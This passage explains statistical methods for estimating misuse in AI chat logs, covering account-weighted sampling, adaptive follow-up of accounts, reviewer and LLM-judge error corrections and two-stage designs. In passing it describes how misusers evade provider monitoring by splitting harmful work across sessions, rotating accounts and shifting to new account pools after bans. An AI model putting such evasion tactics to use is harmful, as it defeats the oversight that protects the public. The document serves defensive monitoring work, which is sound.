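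Accounts differ greatly in size. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic to language models, counted 2,412 clients, of which 29 sent 90 percent of the requests. A random sample of 180 clients would miss all 29 about one time in ten. The company can avoid this by drawing accounts in proportion to their number of conversations and reading the same number from each. An account with 50 conversations is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with five, but reviewers read one-tenth the share of its conversations, so every conversation has the same chance of selection. This is monetary-unit sampling with a size measure that the company knows. The largest accounts would be certain to enter the sample, as invoices larger than the sampling interval are, so the company should make each of them a separate stratum.

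### Forecasting next week

Links also matter when the company wants to predict future violations. Reading all 90,000 conversations in group C would give this week's exact total, but next week's total could be 300 if the operator leaves, or 1,500 if the campaign doubles in size.

Brus distinguishes the average of an actual population from the average of the process that produced it. In a simulated population of 100 similar neighbours, measuring all 100 gave the population's average without error. For estimating the process's average, those 100 measurements were only as informative as about 20 independent ones. The formula for this reduction has the same form as the design effect, with ρ as the average correlation between all pairs of items in the sample.

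A forecast therefore needs a model of how violations arise. Suppose group C averages 300 violations a week from unconnected people, plus one campaign a week that produces 600. If campaigns start at random and last a week, the weekly total averages 900 but typically varies by about 600. If an average of 900 violations a week came from unconnected people, one each, the total would typically vary by only about 30. The company can't learn how often campaigns start by reading more conversations from the same week, so it would have to study many weeks.

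Campaigns can change suddenly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes efforts by three Chinese AI companies to train their models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the companies, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Bans may only move a campaign to other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, operators affiliated with Alibaba quickly shifted to a second pool. Ordinary demand also changes. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked around late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026.

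If one campaign ran through all five weeks, the five-week average proposed for the stratified plan would still be a sound estimate for that period, but a poor forecast of the sixth week.

### Selecting at fixed intervals

A company could take every 146th conversation after a random start, much as auditors select dollars at a fixed interval. The estimate would be unbiased, but two neighbouring conversations could never both be selected. The usual standard error depends on the chance of selecting both conversations in each pair, so it may be badly wrong for this method.

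Even spacing often helps. On Brus's simulated map, averages varied considerably less across evenly spaced samples than across simple random ones. In a chat log, even spacing gives busy and quiet periods proportional shares of the sample. It causes problems when the traffic repeats in step with the sampling interval.

One operator in Anthropic's September report used a program to produce fake Bangladeshi news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Suppose each item were a separate request, so that each batch had 33 requests, and a reviewer took every 33rd one from that operator. Three of the 33 possible starting points would select only stories, and the other 30 would select none. The estimated share of stories would be right on average, but any single sample would give 0 or 100 percent. An interval of 66 would have the same problem, but an interval of 32 would avoid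 it by moving through every position in the batch.

Time-based selection has the same weakness. *A Year in LLM Serving* found daily and weekly cycles throughout the year. *FineServe* (2026), which covers 1.48 billion requests to a global platform, found no pronounced daily cycle because the platform's users were spread around the world. But a single operator on such a platform can still keep regular hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of accounts that were active mostly during business hours in mainland China.

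Suppose an operator works eight hours a day, and reviewers pick one hour at random each week and sample conversations only from that hour every day. In two weeks out of three, they can't draw any of the operator's conversations. In the other weeks, the estimate for that operator is on average three times too high. If reviewers pick a new random hour each day, they miss the operator's working hours on all seven days in only about 6 percent of weeks.

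Reservoir sampling avoids the problem because it uses no interval. A company that wants even spacing can do what auditors do and make a separate random draw within each interval. It can also replace the sample of 616 with 11 fixed-interval samples of 56, each with its own random start. The spread among the 11 estimates then gives a fair standard error even if the traffic has a hidden pattern.

### Following a finding into the rest of the account

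A reviewer who finds one of the operator's violations has good reason to read the rest of the account's conversations. Suppose the account has 1,000 conversations in group C, 600 of which are violations. The random sample contains about seven of them. A reviewer who read the other 993 would find about 596 more violations, a rate of 60 percent, which is twice that of group B.

The company must not count these extra violations as if reviewers had drawn them at random. Adding the 596 to the six in the random sample and multiplying by 146 would give about 88,000 violations in a group of 90,000 conversations. The simplest solution is to act on the extra violations but leave them out of the estimate.

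*Adaptive cluster sampling* lets reviewers include them. Thompson introduced the method in 1990 for rare and clustered populations, according to *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018). It divides the population into *networks*, and reviewers who draw any member of a network are led to all the others. If only a violation triggers a search of the account, the operator's 600 violations form one network. If the other 300 violations are unconnected, each is a network of one, as is every harmless conversation.

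Thompson's estimate replaces each drawn item's value with the average for its network. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) explains that this leaves the population average unchanged, so the random sample still estimates it without bias. For a yes-or-no judgement, the average in the operator's network is 1, so the estimate remains 877. The method would be more useful for severity ratings, because each drawn violation would be given the average severity of all 600.

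Another version divides each network's total by the chance that the random sample reaches it. The chance that 616 draws include at least one of the operator's 600 violations is 98.4 percent, so the company counts the operator's violations as 600 / 0.984, or about 610. Two unconnected violations add 146 each, which brings the estimate to about 902. The standard error falls from 361 to about 223. Reading 993 more random conversations would reduce it just as much but would catch only about ten more violations, so following the account is clearly better in this case.

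The calculation works only if every violation in the network would have led reviewers to all the others. If a payment record leads reviewers from one account to a second, but nothing in the second leads them back to the first, the company can't correctly calculate the chance of finding the network. The calculation must also include every way reviewers could have found the network. For example, if the operator had a violation in group A, which reviewers read in full, reviewers would be certain to find the network, so its 600 violations would count as exactly 600.

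The main practical drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many reviews the method will take. Following this one account would use more than half of the 1,800 reviews left after group A. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) adds that the method is effective only with some prior knowledge of the population's structure. A company should therefore budget separately for follow-up reviews, and have reviewers read a random part of any account too large to finish. Some investigations will exceed any weekly budget. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes ten days spent mapping a single operation.

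### Harm that no single conversation shows

Reviewers can't always recognise a violation by reading one conversation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool that groups conversations by topic, reports a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the company's policy even though no individual conversation did. Miles McCain of Anthropic told Platformer, for *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, that generating keywords for a blog is fine but becomes a problem when someone does it abusively across many accounts.

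Anthropic's September report contains more dangerous examples. A group in northern Yemen split work on guided weapons across many sessions so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. A Russian buyer of goods with military uses made requests for quotes and supplier searches that each looked ordinary. A dating-app company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, and no exchange showed that the company was deceiving its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show that such harm occurs but not how common it is.

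Reviewing more conversations separately would not solve this problem. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts in the campaigns by the three AI companies. A random sample could contain many of these exchanges, and a reviewer might still see only an ordinary request for data analysis. If each conversation is harmless by itself, reviewers would find no violations even if they read the whole log, judging each conversation separately.

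The company also can't expect a random sample to bring together the pieces of a plan. Suppose someone spreads a plan over 20 conversations in group D. Under the Neyman plan, the chance that reviewers draw two or more of them in a week is about 1 in 5,600. Even if they drew two, different reviewers might read them and never compare them.

The sampling unit therefore has to be large enough to contain the harm. To find a plan within one account, reviewers have to sample accounts and judge each as a whole. Anthropic used the account as its unit when it analysed and summarised each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, though these were not a random sample. In the example week, 2,000 reviews would cover 400 of the 200,000 accounts, at five conversations each. If 100 accounts contained such plans, reviewers would have an 18 percent chance of drawing at least one. If the sample contained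 none, the 95 percent upper limit on the number of accounts with such plans would still be about 1,500.

Software could improve those odds by scoring whole accounts. The company could then put suspicious accounts in a separate stratum and sample them more heavily. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to the next. These notes help the model respond safely and currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. Similar notes could help a reviewer judge an account without reading all of it. The company would still need to sample accounts with low scores.

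An account can also be the wrong unit to sample. The fake-news operator in Anthropic's report rotated through 29 accounts. A team in Russia that built software for attack drones had nine accounts but used eight only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who drew one of the nine at random would probably have found nothing wrong. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Thieves who use stolen access keys mix their requests with the owner's.

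For coordinated misuse, the best unit is the operator, meaning the person or organisation behind the activity. Companies discover operators only by investigating, so no company has a complete list to sample from. A company can draw accounts instead, trace the links from each, and divide each drawn account's weight by the number of accounts its operator has. With 400 accounts drawn from 200,000, each one represents 500 accounts. An operator with 29 accounts has 29 chances to enter the sample, so each of its drawn accounts counts as 500 / 29, or about 17 operators. Averaged over all possible samples, the operator then counts once.

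This correction depends on finding all the links. Suppose investigators find only ten of the 29 accounts, whichever one they start from. Each drawn account then counts as 50 operators, and the company counts one operator as 2.9 on average. If operators hide their links well, the company would therefore overestimate the number of separate operators and underestimate the size of each operation.

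## Errors made by reviewers and by LLM judges

The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. An auditor who doubts an invoice can usually check it against a document, such as a delivery note or a record of payment. A reviewer has only the conversation and a written policy, which two careful people can read differently. Auditors would count reviewers' mistakes as nonsampling risk, which does not shrink as people read more conversations. A company can also use an *LLM judge*, a language model used to classify whether a conversation breaks the policy. It can process far more conversations than people can, but it also makes mistakes.

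### How often reviewers agree

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated its models' answers in mental health conversations agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Clear instructions and training can raise agreement. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) introduced a scoring guide for how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians using it gave the same rating only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the question. The developers then incorporated outside feedback and trained the raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes the later test, in which three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five questions. All three agreed on 74.7 percent of the ratings, so pairs agreed about 83 percent of the time.

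Training does not always get reviewers to agree. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to distressed adolescents, went through two rounds of calibration and still found it difficult to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes, and traced this to different clinical principles rather than carelessness. Training can't resolve that kind of disagreement, so a company has to write a more specific policy or decide whose judgement counts.

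Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests in many languages, individual annotators matched the official label on 88.1 percent of simple requests, but on only 72.6 percent of responses that the researchers deliberately placed close to the policy line.

When violations are rare, a high rate of agreement means little. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

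kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked 30 runs of AI agents for policy violations and agreed on 27 of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52 because most runs contained no violation and the two would have agreed on about 79 percent by chance. A committee of three LLMs matched the final human labels on 24 of the 30 runs but found only one of the five violations.

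None of these studies used a random sample of ordinary chats, so the company can't learn from them how often its reviewers would wrongly mark a harmless, low-scoring conversation as a violation. The company's estimates depend heavily on that rate.

### How small error rates distort the estimate

Suppose reviewers recognise every violation but wrongly mark 0.1 percent of harmless conversations as violations. The table shows the estimated totals their reviews would produce, on average.

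| Group | True violations | Harmless conversations counted as violations | Apparent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| B | 2,940 | 7 | 2,947 |
| C | 900 | 89 | 989 |
| D | 180 | 900 | 1,080 |
| Whole log | 4,180 | 996 | 5,176 |

Group D appears to hold six times as many violations as it does, because reviewers mistakenly mark some of its almost 900,000 harmless conversations as violations. These mistakes make the classifier's recall appear to be 60 percent instead of 74. They also obscure changes in the true number of violations. If the true number in group D doubled to 360, the apparent number would rise by only 17 percent.

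Missed violations do less damage. If reviewers overlooked 10 percent of violations, group D would lose 18 of its 180. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the combined effect at Pinterest, where violations are also rare:

relative error ≈ f / θ − (1 − r + f)

Here θ is the true violation rate, f is the share of harmless items wrongly marked as violations (the *false-positive rate*), and r is the share of violations recognised (the *sensitivity*). The second term can't be much larger than 1, but the first grows without limit as violations become rarer. In group D the first term is 0.001 / 0.0002, or 5, an overestimate of 500 percent. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to LLM judges mainly to keep false positives low. Its experts typically find that the judges' false positives are borderline content rather than plainly harmless posts.

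### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows its reviewers' error rates, it can work back to the true violation rate. The apparent rate consists of violations that reviewers recognised and harmless conversations that they marked by mistake:

apparent rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

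true rate = (apparent rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction needs the apparent rate, r and f. In group D, the apparent rate is 0.12 percent, f is 0.1 percent and r is 1, so the formula returns the true rate of 0.02 percent. To estimate r and f, the company needs a set of conversations whose correct labels it knows, usually because experts have decided them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed the same correction for LLM judges.

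Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* works through a real case from the job site. An LLM classified about 4,000 records and marked 56.4 percent as positive. People checked about 100 of them, which gave a sensitivity of 73.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 22.2 percent. The corrected figure was 66.6 percent, with a 95 percent range of 48 to 85 percent. Most of that width comes from the small number of human checks, as the approximate variance shows:

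variance ≈ [variance of the apparent rate + θ² × variance of r + (1 − θ)² × variance of f] / (r − f)²

The formula becomes unstable when r is close to f, meaning that the reviewer or judge marks harmless conversations almost as often as violations, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error in the inputs. If r − f falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the same uncertainty in the inputs produces a standard error eight times as large.

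In group D, the apparent rate is close to f, so the company subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. With 875 reviews, reviewers would mark nothing in about 35 percent of weeks, and in those weeks the corrected estimate would be about minus 900 violations. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but doing so here would raise the average estimate from 180 to about 500. Even if the company knew f exactly, the standard error for group D would be about 1,050 violations, compared with 430 for reviewers who made no mistakes. If it had to estimate f, it would need about 100,000 harmless conversations with settled labels to keep the uncertainty from that estimate to 90 violations.

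The correction can also make an estimate worse if the error rates were measured on a different kind of conversation. If reviewers wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless conversations in group B, where many are close to the policy line, applying that figure to group D would give a negative number of violations almost every week. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with LLM judges that graded exam answers. On biology questions, one judge had an r − f of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Fiedler also simulated a weak judge whose error rates differed greatly between two models. Reusing one model's error rates for the other made the corrected comparison of the two models less accurate than the uncorrected one.

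Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when f reaches about 10% of the measured rate, or when the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Below those levels, they report the uncorrected figure and keep monitoring r and f. In group D, f would be more than 80% of the measured rate. That is far above their threshold, but it is also where the correction works worst.

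### Second reviews and adjudication

A better remedy in group D is to remove the false marks before computing the estimate. Under the Neyman plan, first reviewers would mark only about eight conversations a week in groups C and D combined, so a second person could read them all. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would wrongly mark a given harmless conversation one time in a million, and the 900 false violations in group D would fall to about one. Real mistakes are not fully independent, because two people can misread a vague rule in the same way.

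The company shouldn't require both reviewers to agree before it counts a violation, because if each independently missed 10 percent of violations, the pair would miss 19 percent. When they disagree, the case should go to *adjudication*, in which a third person, usually an expert, makes the final decision. Bentley and colleagues found that ordinary reviewers can do much of this work. Each of their panels included one psychologist, who was the odd one out in only 7 of 113 split votes. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three people caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, and wrongly flagged 1 to 2 points fewer of the harmless items.

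Like the lawyers under the *Broiler Chicken* order, the company also has to recheck some of the conversations that the first reviewer passed as harmless, or its estimate will be too low. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed this kind of check for document searches. They suggested having an authority verify a sample of assessments, rather than relying on participants to appeal decisions they disliked. If the company rechecks a random tenth of the passed conversations, each miss it finds in group B represents ten in the first sample and about 320 in the log.

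Such large weights make the correction noisy. If reviewers miss 10 percent of violations, the uncorrected total for groups B, C and D would be about 400 too low on average, and its typical error would be about 710. Correcting it with one week's random tenth would remove the bias but raise the typical error to about 870. The company would do better to pool several months of second reviews and correct the long-run average.

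The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, as under the *Broiler Chicken* order. The annotator for *AICompanionBench* (2026), a set of conversations with companion chatbots, instead revised the first labels while looking at the predictions of six LLMs. That may have corrected some mistakes, but it isn't an independent measure of how often the annotator or the models were wrong.

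### Letting an LLM judge label first

LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, pairs of people agreed on 88.9 percent of labels, and the judge agreed with individual people on 86.7 percent. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians' ratings correlated more closely with the judge's (0.49) than with each other's (0.41). Neither result justifies using the judge alone to count rare violations, because agreement on selected cases is weak evidence about how many false positives the judge would produce in ordinary traffic.

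A *two-stage design* uses the judge without trusting it. The judge labels every conversation in a large sample, or in a whole group, and people review a random part without seeing its labels. The human reviews show how far the judge's total is from the total that people would have reached. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an estimator from research on missing data. With the judge's label as the prediction of the human one, it becomes:

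estimated rate = average over all N conversations of [J + (c / π) × (H − J)]

J is the judge's label and H is the human label, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The indicator c is 1 if a person checked the conversation and 0 if not, and π is the probability that a person checks it. An unchecked conversation contributes only J to the estimate. For a checked conversation, the difference between H and J also counts, and it represents similar differences among unchecked conversations. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, because the company sets π itself.

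Group C has 90,000 conversations, of which 900 are violations. Suppose a judge labels all of them, correctly marking 80 percent of the violations and wrongly marking 1 percent of the harmless conversations. It marks 1,611 conversations as violations, of which 891 are harmless. People then check the usual random sample of 616 and find six conversations that the judge wrongly marked and one violation that it missed. The judge therefore marked a net five too many in the sample. Each checked conversation represents about 146 in the group, so the corrected total is 1,611 − 5 × 146, or about 880.

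This is no more precise than ignoring the judge, because the judge makes more errors than there are violations. The company can instead use the judge's labels as a control variate, as it could with risk scores, and choose their weight, λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary human review, and setting it to 1 gives essentially the estimator above. The best λ here is about 0.45. The table compares several ways of using the same 616 human reviews.

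| Method for group C | Standard error in violations |
|---|---|
| Human review alone | 361 |
| Judge's total with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 490 |
| Judge's total plus the average human correction | 395 |
| The same with the best λ | 291 |
| Separate human samples of marked and passed conversations | 193 |

In the last row, the judge's label creates two new strata. People review about 103 of the 1,611 conversations the judge marked and 513 of those it passed, and the company uses the ordinary stratified estimate. This works best because the judge affects both which conversations people read and how the estimate is calculated.

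Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise of the three corrections in the middle rows and the version with the best λ is the most precise. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a random tenth of the data. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the intervals with a tuned λ were 27 to 30 points wide. In some tests, none of the uncorrected judge's intervals contained the true rate.

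*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when there are very few human labels, r and f should be restricted to a plausible range calculated from those labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or 30 percent when combined with stratifying by the judge's confidence. The restriction introduces some bias if the true error rates are outside the range.

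### Whether a judge saves human reviews

In their October 2026 experiment, Choi and colleagues asked whether correcting a judge takes fewer human labels than simply reviewing a random sample. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has text questions, and MMMU-Pro also includes images. For each pair, the researchers calculated a ratio:

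labels for direct review / labels for correcting the judge = θ(1 − θ)(r − f)² / [θ√(r(1 − r)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]²

Here θ is the share of answers that are correct, r is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A ratio above 1 means using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed.

Only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro had a ratio above 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet its ratio was 0.25, so correcting for its errors would take four times as many human labels as direct review. Because GPT-5.5 answers most questions correctly, a judge that accepts nearly everything will look accurate while rarely catching an error. The ratio also overstates the judges' value, because it assumes unlimited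 free judgements and ignores the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for people to label. With the judge's running costs included, using a judge saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09 in the best of the six cases, and more than $21.55 in the worst.

In May 2026, Kim calculated a more favourable answer but didn't test it by experiment. It depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If a study needs the precision that 200 human reviews would give on their own, 65 are enough when R² is 0.70 and there are 2,000 LLM ratings. More LLM ratings could reduce that number by at most five, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, human reviews.

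Kim also considered checking items at a higher rate if they were of a kind on which the judge is less reliable. Compared with using the judge and checking every kind at the same rate, this saved up to 12.9 percent of the human reviews when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2 percent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are in addition to those from using the judge.

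The largest reported gain is at Pinterest where, according to Dobi and colleagues, labelling with LLMs costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster, at comparable quality. They compared both with labels that experts had settled, the kind of reference set that *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three LLMs scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single human reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall. Individual models varied more. In one area, recall (the share of violations found) was 14 points lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the human reviewer, and 4 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

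These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Pinterest compares the price of one LLM label with the price of one human label. Choi and colleagues count the human labels needed to correct a judge from scratch for each model it grades, whereas Pinterest can use one validated judge for every item it samples. Pinterest also leaves the judge's error uncorrected as long as monitoring shows that it is small. It mainly wants to notice changes in what it measures, and a steady error distorts those changes less than it distorts the measured level.

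Much of the gap between the two academic results comes from the choice of estimator. Choi and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, while Kim uses a method that weights the judge by a factor λ, which is small when the judge is weak. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of correct answers and 40.2 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs about four times as many human labels as direct review, while Kim's method with the best λ needs about a fifth fewer than direct review. With few labels, though, the company may choose λ badly and lose some of that reduction.

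LLM labels are least useful where violations are rarest. If the company replaced group D's 875 human reviews with ten times as many LLM labels, and the LLM wrongly marked 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, the standard error would fall from 430 to about 330, but the estimate would be about 900 too high. Correcting the judge with human checks doesn't help much either. The judge from the group C example would have an R² of 0.35 in group C but only about 0.01 in group D, so even the best λ would save about 1 percent of the human reviews in group D.

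Using that judge to create strata works far better. If it labelled all of group D, and people reviewed about 146 of the conversations it marked and 729 of those it passed, the standard error would fall from 430 to about 230. Kim's savings from stratifying are smaller, partly because the formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in every stratum, whereas here nearly all the conversations the judge passes are harmless. But using the judge this way would not lower the auditor's upper limit. If people found no violations in the 729 passed conversations, the rest of those it passed could still contain about 3,650. If they instead found none in a sample of 875 from the whole group, the limit would be 3,080.
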